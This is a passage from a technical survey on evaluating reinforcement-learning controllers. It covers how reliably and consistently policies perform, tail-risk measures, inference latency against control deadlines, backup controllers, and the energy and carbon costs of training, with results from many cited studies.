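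They divided each PPO run on their seven tasks into early, middle and late phases. In each phase they compared the three rules described earlier for choosing a policy: keep the last one, keep the one that did best in recent training episodes, or evaluate policies separately and keep the best.

Separate evaluation had a larger advantage over keeping the last policy when training was less stable. Excluding ties, it found a better policy in 66% of comparisons when degradation was below 0.25, in 95% when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and in all comparisons when it was above 0.75. Using recent training episodes to choose a policy was only slightly better than keeping the last one. Those episodes give a biased estimate of the newest policy's performance because PPO also learns from them and they come from a mixture of several policies.

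The gain is often moderate, however. Echevarrieta and colleagues also scored each chosen policy from 0 for the worst policy of the run to 1 for the best. Keeping the last policy gave a median score of at least 0.75 in 20 of the 21 combinations of task and phase, all except the early phase of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Separate evaluation reached that level in all 21, even though its score accounted for the better policies that training might have found in the time spent on evaluation.

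Evaluation used about 20% as many resources as learning, with five episodes for each policy tested. Echevarrieta and colleagues chose those two settings because they gave the highest accuracy on the same tasks, so the results may somewhat favour the method. They tested only PPO. An algorithm that reuses old data may update its policy many more times for the same experience, which would leave more policies to check.

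Given these results, the importance of instability during training depends on where the agent learns. A temporary drop in performance requires only some extra evaluation if training happens in a simulator and every policy can be saved. When a robot learns while it works, every drop is a period of bad control, so Chan and colleagues' metrics of reliability over time matter far more.

Saving the best of many policies also introduces a bias. The policy with the highest average over five episodes is selected partly for its luck, so its evaluation score tends to be too high. Echevarrieta and colleagues avoided this by re-evaluating every policy from 500 other starting states.

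### Reward functions compared by reliability

Reliability metrics can also compare different rewards for the same algorithm. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated computer networks against an attacker who spreads from machine to machine. Each reward function has its own scale, so they could not use return to compare the agents. Instead, they counted compromised machines at each step, taking the higher of the number during the step and the number at its end. A lower score is better.

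One study compared simple rewards with the detailed ones that network-defence simulators normally use. The simplest gives +1 for each step on which no machine is compromised. Another version adds −1 when every machine is compromised, and a third gives only that penalty. The detailed rewards subtract a point for every compromised machine, and one of them also penalises defensive actions. Each combination had 25 training runs, followed by 1,000 evaluation episodes with the final policies.

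In Yawning Titan, the simpler of two simulators, the reward of +1 and −1 gave an average of 2.0 compromised machines, and 2.2 in the worst 5% of results. The most detailed reward gave 6.2 and 6.5. The ranking was the same by average and by worst case.

In the second simulator, MiniCAGE, which has 13 machines in three subnetworks, the average and the worst 5% of results ranked the rewards differently. The simple +1 reward had the best average score, 1.29 against 1.41 for the simulator's default reward (lower is better). In the worst 5% of results, it scored 3.11 and the default scored 2.02. Bates and colleagues conclude that the simple rewards produce lower-risk policies, but in their MiniCAGE results the default reward was less risky by this measure. A network owner who fears one disastrous intrusion more than several small ones has reason to keep the default reward.

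Stable training does not guarantee good performance. In Yawning Titan, the training curves for the penalty-only reward varied about as little as those for the other simple rewards, by Chan and colleagues' measure of spread over time. But its agents consistently learned little and had by far the worst defence, with an average of 10.3 compromised machines.

Bates and colleagues also report a modified measure of spread between runs, which is 0.46 for the +1 reward in MiniCAGE and 0.31 for the default. Before taking the IQR, they subtract a mean from each run's result and divide by a standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same 25 runs, doubling every difference between runs would leave the measure unchanged, because the division removes the size of the spread. A count of successful runs is easier to interpret. In the largest Yawning Titan network, with 50 machines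 and the defender moving first, 23 of the 25 runs with the +1 reward learned a perfect defence. The average across all 25 was still 1.36 compromised machines, so the other two runs must have averaged about 17. The IQR of these 25 runs is 0, and only a worst-case measure or a count of failures reveals the two bad ones.

### Rollouts of one policy

Once training is over, the owner of a machine has one policy and needs to know how much its episodes differ. The worst episodes need separate attention, as an example with safety costs shows. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a typical limit of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes average 100. This policy would count as safe under the criterion used for the *CRAX* results in the previous section, which was an average cost below 25.

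Real policies behave in a similar way. Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms designed to respect cost limits on PointGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot drives to goals among hazards. CPO, which restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays within the limit, had the lowest mean cost by a wide margin:

| Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
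| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC with an adaptive penalty | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO is the only one of the five algorithms with a mean cost within the limit of 25. When they are ranked by cost in the worst 10% of episodes, it comes fourth, and all five far exceed the limit. The figures average three training runs, or four for PPO, so the small gap between CPO and FOCOPS means little, but the gap between 19 and 139 is large enough to matter regardless. Stricter constraints did not help on this task, because return fell towards zero before the worst episodes came within the limit. But on two simulated running robots, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept a high return.

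Flageat and colleagues study the same problem for return, using the example of a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, about one day a week. Another makes a slightly plainer breakfast every morning. The two have the same expected return, but most people would choose the second. Flageat and colleagues call this consistency policy reproducibility, and they measure it under the same random disturbances as in training. Robustness, a policy's ability to cope with conditions it never met in training, is a separate property.

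Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the results from their own median:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\left(\left|R_i - \text{median}(R)\right|\right)$$

They combine it with the mean return $P_\pi$ in a score that they borrow from Bayesian optimisation, where it has the name lower confidence bound:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

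Here $\sigma_\pi$ is the spread, and the user chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the ordinary expected return. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in CVaR, which is a fraction of the results.

If the first robot's good breakfasts are all equally good, more than half of its results equal the median, so the MAD is 0. The burnt eggs then have no effect on the score, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The IQR is also 0, because the failures make up less than a quarter of the results. CVaR, the standard deviation and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would all separate the two robots.

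In their experiments, Flageat and colleagues played 256 rollouts with each trained policy on two simulated robots, with ten training runs per algorithm. They compared SAC and TD3 with evolution strategies (ES), and with a version of ES that trains on a mixture of mean return and low spread. These are the results on Ant when the starting position varies at random:

| | SAC | TD3 | ES | ES trained for low spread |
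|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 7269 | 4796 | 5306 | 5156 |
| MAD | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Score with MAD, $\alpha = 2000$ | 3646 | 2394 | 4627 | 4865 |
| Score with IQR, $\alpha = 20$ | 5482 | 1736 | 4803 | 4852 |
| Score with standard deviation, $\alpha = 2$ | 5722 | 3199 | 5202 | 5115 |

SAC has the highest mean return but falls behind both versions of ES when $\alpha$ is 2000. The reversal depends on this very large $\alpha$. Half of SAC's episodes are within 1.7 points of the median on a task where it scores more than 7000. A user would prefer ES only if they were willing to give up around 1400 points of mean return to lower the MAD by one point. SAC stays ahead when the IQR or the standard deviation replaces the MAD, at the values of $\alpha$ in the table.

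The measures in the table also describe the same policy very differently. The standard deviation implied by SAC's scores is about 770, more than 400 times its MAD, which suggests that most episodes are almost identical and a few are far worse. An owner would worry about those few, but the MAD does not reflect them.

Results from the same robot with random noise added to its actions are better evidence for a reversal. SAC's mean return was 6752, against 4349 for ES. With standard deviation as the measure of spread and $\alpha = 2$, SAC scored 3523, ES scored 3987, and the version trained for low spread scored 4674. ES overtakes SAC once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.7, a much less extreme preference.

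Flageat and colleagues' claim that the ES policies are more reproducible under every type of noise holds on Ant but not on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On HalfCheetah, plain ES had a larger MAD than TD3 under four of the five types, and its mean return with noisy starts was less than half of SAC's. The case for choosing ES for its reliability therefore rests mainly on the Ant results.

### How would anyone set alpha?

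The number $\alpha$ is how many points of mean return the user would give up to reduce the spread by one point. Flageat and colleagues let the user choose $\alpha$, and they note that if return and spread are on the same normalised scale, $\alpha$ trades a percentage of one for a percentage of the other. Their tables use raw units, though, and $\alpha$ goes from 2000 to 20 to 2 on the same task as the measure of spread changes. Readers therefore need to know the reward scale and the measure of spread to interpret a value of $\alpha$.

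One way to find it is to ask the owner to choose between a sure result and a gamble, as Knox and colleagues did to check driving rewards. Controller B has a mean return of 900 and a standard deviation of 300. Suppose the owner would be just as happy with a controller that always returned 840. Then

$$900 - 300\alpha = 840$$

which gives $\alpha = 0.2$. The answer may change with the gamble, so it is worth asking about several.

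A researcher who does not know the eventual user can instead report the value of $\alpha$ at which the ranking changes. For SAC and ES on Ant with noisy starts, that value is about 2.7 if spread is measured by the standard deviation. The owner in the example above, with an $\alpha$ of 0.2, would choose SAC without needing to settle on an exact $\alpha$.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean return has a deeper flaw, because it penalizes a policy for unusually good results. For example, if one policy always returns 500 and another returns 500 in half its episodes and 1000 in the rest, the second never returns less than the first. But the second has a mean of 750 and a standard deviation of 250, so with $\alpha = 2$ it scores $750 - 2 \times 250 = 250$, while the first scores 500.

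CVaR avoids this, since the worst 10% of episodes average 500 for both policies. It doesn't measure the better episodes, so the mean return must be reported too. The user still has to choose a fraction, but that is easier to relate to daily use than a penalty per point of spread. For a robot that cooks breakfast every day, the worst 10% is about three breakfasts a month.

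## Can the policy compute its action in time?

A controller that sends 50 commands per second has 20 ms for each one, called the control period. Most simulators do not enforce this limit, because they pause until the policy returns an action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this turn-based interaction. Chess works this way, but a real pole keeps falling while the policy computes its next action.

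*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* points out that a paused environment suits AI agents that write code, because the code does not change while the agent thinks. A real plant cannot be paused, so it keeps changing while the policy computes its action, and larger networks take longer to compute. Ramstedt and Pal note that researchers avoided this problem by pausing the simulator or by keeping the policy so small that its inference time was negligible. To test a policy in real time, Riemer and colleagues had to run the environment in a separate process, so that it kept running while the policy computed.

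### What happens when an action is late

Suppose the control period is 20 ms and the policy needs 35 ms.

1. At 0 ms the controller reads the sensors and the policy starts computing.
2. At 20 ms a new command is due, but the policy has not finished. Some default behaviour has to run the plant, and often the motors simply hold the previous command.
3. At 35 ms the policy finishes. If the motors accept commands only at the start of a period, the action takes effect at 40 ms.
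4. The action suits the state at 0 ms. A robot moving at 2 m/s is now 8 cm further on.
5. The policy reads the sensors again and the cycle repeats, so the plant gets 25 new commands per second instead of 50.

The harm from this delay depends on how fast the plant changes. For an upright pole with its weight at the tip, a small tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every $\sqrt{L/g}$ seconds, where $L$ is the pole's length and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. That time is 0.32 seconds for a 1 m pole and 0.10 seconds for a 10 cm pole. In the 40 ms before the action takes effect, the tilt grows by 13% for the long pole and 49% for the short one.

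If a policy that balances a pole takes 35 ms to compute its action, the pole tilts further in the meantime and the old action becomes too weak. When the pole swings back, the policy is still reacting to the earlier tilt and keeps pushing after the pole has passed upright. Beyond a certain delay, each swing is larger than the last and the pole falls. The same 35 ms would make no difference to a building's heating system that needs a new command every few minutes.

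### Why the slowest actions matter more than the mean

Reading the sensors and delivering the command to the motors take up part of the control period. If they take 4 ms and 3 ms of a 20 ms period, the policy has 13 ms left for inference.

Suppose one policy always takes 12 ms to compute an action, while another takes 5 ms for 98% of its actions and 60 ms for the other 2%. The second policy's mean is 6.1 ms, about half the first's, but at 50 actions per second it misses the 20 ms deadline about once a second. Each time, the motors hold the old command for 80 ms instead of 20 ms.

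Engineers look at tail latency, the inference time of the slowest actions. At 50 actions per second, if 99.9% arrive in time, one is late every 20 seconds on average. A controller that may miss only one deadline an hour can be late on only one action in 180,000. Late actions also tend to come in groups, because a busy processor or a congested network usually stays that way for more than one period.

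Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, tested a driving policy in a highway simulator that kept running while the policy computed its action. They trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of TD3, and added either a constant delay or random delays with a given average. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit another vehicle if neither changed course. The table gives its 10th percentile, and higher is better.

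| Average delay | Time to collision, fixed delay | Time to collision, random delay | Lane departures, fixed delay | Lane departures, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 28.0 s | 28.0 s | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.10 s | 25.0 s | 17.6 s | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0.15 s | 20.7 s | 15.4 s | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.20 s | 16.9 s | 14.5 s | 23% | 12% |
| 0.30 s | 11.7 s | 12.7 s | 54% | 28% |

A fixed delay of 0.10 s did little harm, but random delays with the same average cut the time to collision by more than a third and made lane departures about 60 times as likely, probably because some random delays are far longer than the average. In their formal model, Su and colleagues assume that delays are roughly exponentially distributed, which would make about one in seven more than twice the average.

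At averages of 0.20 s and above, lane departures were more common with the fixed delay. This also fits an exponential distribution, since at an average of 0.20 s about 40% of delays would be under 0.10 s, short enough for the policy to tolerate. The mean delay can therefore understate or overstate the risk of lane departure, so engineers need to know how often delays exceed what the plant can tolerate.

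The choice of safety measure also matters. With a fixed delay of 0.30 s, the car was leaving its lane more than half the time, but the median headway (the time gap to the vehicle in front) was 4.7 s, compared with 4.8 s without delay.

### Training for the delay

One remedy is to include the delay in the training problem. Ramstedt and Pal give the policy exactly one control period to choose each action. While it computes, the previous action is still driving the plant, so the policy needs to know both the current state and that action:

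$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at the start of the period, $a_t$ is the action already in progress, and $a_{t+1}$ is the action the policy is computing. Ramstedt and Pal prove that this setting is equivalent to an ordinary turn-based problem in which the state includes the last action, so an existing algorithm can train on it without modification.

Ramstedt and Pal found that SAC's returns on simulated robots fell when each action took effect one step late. A delayed action affects neither the immediate reward nor the next state, so SAC needs two updates to learn what it previously learned in one. Their own algorithm, real-time actor-critic (RTAC), avoids this by building the known delay into its updates. With the delay, RTAC learned faster than SAC and reached higher returns. In four of six tasks, it even beat SAC run without the delay.

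Timing only partly explains that last result. RTAC uses one network both to choose actions and to estimate values, and Ramstedt and Pal suggest that this is why it could beat SAC without the delay. The framework also assumes that inference fits within one period. Making the policy faster than that doesn't help, because its action takes effect only at the next observation.

Ideally, the control period would equal the inference time, so that the policy starts computing the next action as soon as it finishes the last. But if the period is very short, learning can fail altogether. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) explains that when each action lasts only an instant, the difference in value between a good and a bad one can be smaller than the error in the learned value function.

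### Running several copies at once

Riemer and colleagues deal with policies that take longer than one period. They use the split of regret described earlier, in which one part comes from inaction, the time when a default behaviour runs the plant. If the plant needs an action every $\tau_M$ seconds and the policy supplies one every $\tau_I$ seconds, the worst-case loss from inaction per second is proportional to

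$$\frac{1}{\tau_M} - \frac{1}{\tau_I}$$

If the control period is 20 ms and the policy produces an action every 40 ms, 25 of the 50 steps each second have no new action. More training does not reduce this number, so a slow policy that computes one action at a time keeps losing reward even when well trained.

One remedy for slow inference is to run several copies of the policy with staggered starting times. If inference takes 40 ms, one copy can start at 0, 40 and 80 ms, and another at 20, 60 and 100 ms. Together they deliver a new action every 20 ms, although each action is based on an observation 40 ms old. A policy that needs 100 ms would require five copies to match that rate.

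Variable inference times make it harder to space the copies of the policy. Riemer and colleagues' first method makes every copy wait until the longest inference time seen so far has passed, which spaces the actions evenly but needs more copies. Their second method spaces the copies by the mean inference time, which needs fewer copies but makes the intervals between actions uneven and the task harder to learn.

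Staggering removes the inaction but not the delay. In the worst case, the loss from delay grows with $1 - p^n$, where $n$ is the number of plant steps that pass during inference and $p$ is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With $p = 0.99$, $1 - p^n$ is about 2% for two steps and 10% for ten.

Riemer and colleagues trained DQN on Game Boy games at their normal speed of about 60 frames per second. In Tetris, policies with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they computed one action at a time. Running staggered copies of the policy scored much higher, even with about a billion parameters. In Atari games, policies could beat human scores in Krull, which is predictable, despite long delays, but struggled to reach human level in Boxing, where the opponent behaves randomly.

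The method needs a lot of hardware. Every copy had its own processor core, and some experiments used several machines. A robot's onboard computer may have no spare cores, and copies that share one graphics processor compete for its memory.

### Small networks, planners and solvers

Controllers differ in how much they compute at run time. A small policy network computes each action in one pass, with all the heavy computation done in training. A planner such as TD-MPC also uses its learned model to search for an action at every step. Model predictive control (MPC) usually relies on a model that engineers derive from physics. At every step it solves an optimisation problem over a short horizon and applies only the first action.

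Reiter and colleagues note that engineers can usually put a tight upper limit on a policy network's inference time. They often can't do this for the time to solve an MPC problem with a nonlinear model, though they can for simpler problems, such as convex quadratic ones. The nonlinear solver may also fail to find a solution that satisfies the constraints. A starting guess close to the solution speeds up the solver.

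The extra computing can be worthwhile. Reiter and colleagues report that most studies find MPC performs better than reinforcement learning when an accurate model of the plant is available. MPC's cost was less than 4% lower in two of these studies and 16% lower in a third. Studies with poor models sometimes found that reinforcement learning performed better.

On/off decisions make MPC much slower. With five switches to set for each of 24 steps ahead, there are $2^{120}$ possible combinations. Solvers rule out most of them early, but in the worst case they have to check them all. Oliveira da Silva, Dabiri and De Schutter (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control with Applications to Microgrids*, train a policy offline to make the on/off decisions. The online solver then handles only the continuous quantities, such as power flows, which is much easier. In simulations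 of a small power grid, this greatly reduced computing time with little loss of quality. A policy trained to copy optimal solutions came closer to the optimum, but the one trained by reinforcement learning met all the constraints more often.

In *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces*, Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar (2026) measured how much decision times can differ between learned methods on the same task. Each action in their tasks combines a choice of move with a number, such as a shot and where to aim it. The results below are for Platform, a simple platform game, and each time is the median over 1,000 decisions on one processor thread.

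| Method | How it chooses an action | Time per decision | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DQN | one pass through a network | 0.11 ms | 0.84 |
| HyAR | one pass through a network | 0.34 ms | 0.98 |
| HYLI | one pass, trained with a learned model | 1.29 ms | 1.00 |
| DLPA | plans with a learned model | 108 ms | 0.97 |

The slowest method takes almost 1,000 times as long as the fastest to choose an action. DLPA makes fewer than ten decisions per second on this task because each decision takes at least 30,000 steps of its learned model. But it needed only about 1,500 steps of experience to reach the target return, compared with 4,500 for HYLI and 25,000 for HyAR.

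HYLI, Cilan and colleagues' own method, uses its learned model only during training, so it can plan extensively without slowing down the final policy. However, each training run takes tens of hours. The software also affects the comparison, because DLPA's released code evaluates the possible moves one after another, and took 1.1 seconds per decision on the largest task, which has 1,024 moves.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses planning to make a trained policy more robust to changes in the robot, such as a heavier torso. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, each decision took 90 to 150 ms, depending on the graphics processor. An action in Gymnasium's Hopper covers 8 ms of simulated time, so even the fastest decision would arrive 11 steps late. The reported gain in robustness therefore depends on the simulator pausing during each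 decision. On Reacher, a simple arm, a decision took 14 to 24 ms and an action covers 20 ms, so some of the processors would be fast enough.

### How much return does a faster policy lose?

A controller can save time by planning only at some steps. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) introduces Fast-TD-MPC, which trains a small network to copy the decisions of the TD-MPC2 planner. At each step, it measures how far the current state is from states the network has visited before. The network acts in familiar states and the planner acts in unfamiliar ones. Raising the threshold for "unfamiliar" makes the controller faster, but the network then acts in states that are less familiar to it.

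Goh and colleagues tried two definitions of a familiar state. The first includes every state the network visited. The second includes only those where the network earned at least as much reward as the planner typically did at the same point in an episode. These are the average results on the DeepMind Control Suite:

| Controller | Mean return | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Planner at every step | 820 | 27.3 ms |
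| First definition, five thresholds | 829, 823, 785, 745, 650 | 19.4, 12.2, 6.5, 3.8, 1.9 ms |
| Second definition, three thresholds | 784, 764, 744 | 10.8, 8.1, 6.4 ms |
| Small network only | 623 | 1.6 ms |

With the second definition, cutting computation time from 10.8 to 6.4 ms lowers return by 40 points. The first definition is better here, with a return of 785 points at 6.5 ms. Time can fall from 27.3 to 12.2 ms with no loss of return, but below about 6 ms, each further millisecond saved lowers return much more. Each average has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±55 to ±90 points across tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

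The trade-off is different on other tasks. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the small network alone succeeded 87% of the time and the planner 84%, so planning did not help. On ManiSkill2, another set of manipulation tasks, the threshold that gave 785 in the table cut the success rate from 65% to 32%.

Fast-TD-MPC misses the 20 ms control period whenever it calls the planner, which takes about 26 ms, even though its mean time per action is 6.5 ms. At this setting, it called the planner on 18% of steps, which at 50 actions per second means nine late commands every second. When Goh and colleagues disturbed the simulated robots with noise, pushes and changes in gravity, the share rose to 45%, so the controller would be late most often when something had gone wrong. The returns do not reflect these delays because the simulator waits for the planner. One possible fix is to let the small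 network act on time while the planner runs in the background, but the planner's actions would then be based on old states.

*FlexLoop* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the amount of computation inside the network. Its policies pass the state through the same block several times, refining the decision each time. Ordinary training gives a policy that works well only after the full number of passes. FlexLoop trains it further so that the decision after each pass resembles the decision after the next pass. At run time, the policy stops when two successive decisions nearly agree.

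When an agent had to carry four boxes to their targets, the original five-pass policy succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, and the FlexLoop version succeeded in 99.3% with an average of 3.85 passes. On arrangements of boxes that were not in the training data, the FlexLoop version succeeded in 54% of episodes and the five-pass policy in 51%, a difference within the variation between runs. A ten-pass policy succeeded in 66% of episodes on these new arrangements but took about twice as long, so more computation can still help on a task that looks solved in training. Wang and colleagues chose the stopping threshold separately for each environment, which may somewhat overstate the savings on a new task.

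The largest reduction in passes, 43%, came on a puzzle about switching off lights. FlexLoop reduces the mean computing time but not the longest, because a hard state can still take all five passes. The engineer therefore has to set the control period for five passes.

### Backup controllers for late actions

Actions will sometimes be late on any real system, so an engineer can also plan for them. Su and colleagues put a switch between the driving policy and the car. If the delay passes a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, one of two simple rule-based controllers takes over. The two limits and two controllers give four settings, and the switch can choose among them at random with fixed probabilities.

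To find good probabilities, Su and colleagues wrote the switch as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. They converted it into a probability model and used a model checker, a program that computes how likely each outcome is in such a model. They set targets for controller cost, close approaches, short headways and lane departures. The checker found that no mix of the settings could meet one strict set of targets, and then found the mix that came closest. Tests of that mix in the simulator gave these results:

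| Average random delay | Time to collision, without and with switch | Lane departures, without and with switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 17.6 s, 17.3 s | 0.6%, 4.1% |
| 0.20 s | 14.5 s, 23.7 s | 12%, 17% |
| 0.30 s | 12.7 s, 37.7 s | 28%, 36% |

The switch kept the car much further from collisions when delays were long, but it made lane departures more common at every delay, even though Su and colleagues count staying in the lane among the safety requirements that the backup controllers are meant to protect. With an average delay of 0.10 s, the switch slightly reduced the time to collision and raised lane departures about sevenfold, so the car would have done better without it, except for a somewhat longer median headway. Su and colleagues had tuned the mix for an average delay of 0.20 s, so engineers need to know the real delays before they install a backup controller.

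### How to measure inference time

A timing result applies only to the computer that produced it, so engineers should test on the machine that will run the controller. Herremans and colleagues found a 1.7-fold timing difference between graphics processors on the same task, and a robot may carry a much slower one. Reducing computation also does not always save much time. When Goh and colleagues cut the planner's candidate action sequences from 512 to 64, the return fell by 22%, but the time fell only from 27.3 to 26.9 ms because fixed overheads on the graphics processor took up most of it.

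Tests should compute one action at a time (a batch size of one), as Cilan and colleagues did. FlexLoop's fastest reported time, 127 ms, is for 32,768 simulated environments together, so it measures how much work the processor can do in parallel, not how long one robot would wait for one action.

The reported median computation time gives no information about the slowest actions. Percentiles such as the 99th and 99.9th are more useful, but estimating them takes many measurements. If 1,000 decisions all arrive in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which at 50 actions per second is one late action every seven seconds. An hour of running at 50 actions per second gives 180,000 decisions. If none of them is late, the failure rate is probably below one in 60,000, or one late action every 20 minutes.

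The measured time should run from when the sensor takes its reading to when the motor receives the command. This includes communication and copying data between processors, which Herremans and colleagues counted. It should exclude the simulator's computation. Goh and colleagues' times include that computation, which adds little on the Control Suite but accounts for about 11 of the 46 ms per step reported for the planner on ManiSkill2.

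The timing and the return must also be measured with the same settings. Herremans and colleagues list a planning depth of 40 steps for Hopper but timed the planner at a depth of 20, so the planner used for their main results is probably slower than the reported 90 to 150 ms. Evaluators can connect timing and return directly by recording the delays on the real computer, replaying them in the simulator and reporting the return under those delays, along with the share of late actions and what the plant does when an action is late.

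## What do training and running a policy cost in time, energy and carbon?

Computing an action takes electricity as well as time, and training takes far more of both. The invented controllers C and D differed thirtyfold in training energy, but their returns did not reflect this. The policy also affects how much energy the machine it controls uses. Researchers use "sustainable reinforcement learning" to describe savings in either computing energy or the machine's energy, though the two have different causes and often differ greatly in size.

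### Computing energy and plant energy

Computing energy is what computers use to train or run the policy, as distinct from plant energy, which the controlled system uses. *SustainGym*, by Yeh, Li and colleagues, provides five simulated tasks that are mostly about plant energy. In one, the policy heats the rooms of a building, and the reward falls with both discomfort and energy use. In another, it schedules charging for electric cars, and the reward falls with the carbon dioxide emitted, so the policy does better by charging when the grid is clean. The policy's own computing energy does not affect the reward. The boundary between the two kinds of energy can shift, as in a third task where the plant is a data centre and the policy postpones low-priority jobs to hours with cleaner electricity.

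Policies that need the same computing power can differ greatly in how much energy the controlled system uses. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three policies that share one small network and need almost the same onboard computing power. All the energy savings came from the thrusters. Limiting measured power saved energy consistently, while adding an effort penalty to the reward did so unreliably.

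For a moving robot, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, in *Balancing Actuation and Computing Energy in Motion Planning*, add the two kinds of energy together:

$$E_{\text{total}} = \frac{P_a}{v_a}\, l + P_c\, t_c$$

Here $P_a$ is the power of the motors, $v_a$ the speed, $l$ the length of the path, $P_c$ the power of the computer and $t_c$ the computing time. A toy car in Sudhakar and colleagues' examples draws 4.9 W at 5.4 m/s, or 0.91 joules per metre. An embedded graphics processor that draws 7.5 W uses as much energy in one second as the car uses in driving 8.25 m. If the planner searches for two more seconds and finds a path 10 m shorter, the computer uses 15 more joules to save about 9 joules of driving. They therefore built a planner that stops when more searching is expected to use more energy than it saves.

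The share of a robot's energy that goes to computing depends on the robot and the size of the network. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports that running its small policies on a microcontroller takes about 0.01% of the power budget of a palm-sized quadrotor. *CREATE* (2026) examines robots that run large AI models and lists several common configurations in which computing uses at least as much energy as the motors. It estimates that more efficient computing would extend these robots' battery life by 15–30%. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of 79 studies, describes motors as the main consumer of energy, and 55 of the studies tried to save energy by improving the robot's motion.

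### From power draw to carbon

Energy is power multiplied by time, and carbon is energy multiplied by the emissions of the local grid:

$$\text{energy (kWh)} = \frac{\text{average power (W)} \times \text{hours}}{1000}$$

$$\text{carbon (kg)} = \text{energy (kWh)} \times \text{grid intensity (kg/kWh)}$$

A computer that draws an average of 300 W uses 3 kWh in ten hours of training. The table uses the average grid carbon intensities for 2025 from the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026).

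| Grid | Intensity | Carbon from 3 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 170 g/kWh | 0.5 kg |
| World average | 435 g/kWh | 1.3 kg |
| China | 530 g/kWh | 1.6 kg |
| India | 695 g/kWh | 2.1 kg |

The same training run on the same computer emits four times as much carbon in India as in the European Union. If a paper reports only that a run emitted 1.6 kg, the run could have used 3 kWh in China or more than 9 kWh in Europe, so readers cannot tell from emissions alone which of two algorithms needed more electricity.

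In Yeh and colleagues' Californian data, the marginal emissions rate, which is the extra carbon dioxide emitted for each extra kWh of demand, also changes with the time of day and between two neighbouring utilities.

Energy figures should come with a description of the hardware for a similar reason. If a newer processor finished the same training in twelve hours at 150 W, it would use 1.8 kWh instead of 3 kWh, even though the algorithm had not changed. A useful report gives the energy, the processor, the place and the date, so that readers can recalculate the carbon emissions for their own grid.

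### How accurate are software meters?

Most researchers measure energy with software. CodeCarbon, a widely used open-source library, reads the processors' own power sensors at short intervals and adds up the results. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) gives its sum:

$$E = \left(E_{\text{GPU}} + E_{\text{CPU}} + \hat{E}_{\text{memory}}\right) \times \text{PUE}$$

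The memory term is an estimate. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so it accounts for cooling. The sum leaves out losses in the computer's power supply, among other things.

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared software estimates of energy use with readings from an energy meter while a workstation ran 50 image and language models. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20–30% too low. Multiplying the processor's rated power by the running time gave errors between −40% and +40%, with overestimates for small models and underestimates for large ones. This method assumed 300 W, but the workstation drew 534 W with the most demanding model.

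Fischer tested only trained models, on one machine. His errors were usually more than ten times as large when the models ran on the CPU alone, which is a concern for reinforcement learning because many simulators run on the CPU.

Readings from a graphics processor's power sensor can also be misleading. On Nvidia's A100, the sensor averages power over only 25 ms of every 100 ms. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared readings from Nvidia's standard tool with those from an external power meter on nine workloads. Running a workload once and relying on the tool's reading gave an average error of 39%, which a more careful procedure reduced to 5%.

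If a meter reads 25% low for every algorithm on the same machine, their ranking by energy use stays the same. But the errors are not always equal, so a 10% or 20% difference between two algorithms may be only measurement error, though a fourfold difference is less likely to be.

### Seven algorithms on ten Atari games

*Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gardner, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used CodeCarbon to measure the energy used to train seven algorithms on ten Atari games, with one million steps per game. Augmented random search (ARS) works much like evolution strategies. TRPO is the predecessor of PPO, A2C is a simpler relative of PPO, and RecurrentPPO is PPO with a network that has memory. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that learns the distribution of returns. In the table, performance per kWh is a normalised score divided by energy.

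| Algorithm | Energy per game | Training time | Performance per kWh | Games with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 2.83 kWh | 384 s | 0.081 | 0 |
| TRPO | 10.96 kWh | 692 s | 0.048 | 5 |
| DQN | 11.60 kWh | 694 s | 0.030 | 1 |
| PPO | 12.45 kWh | 1,064 s | 0.040 | 2 |
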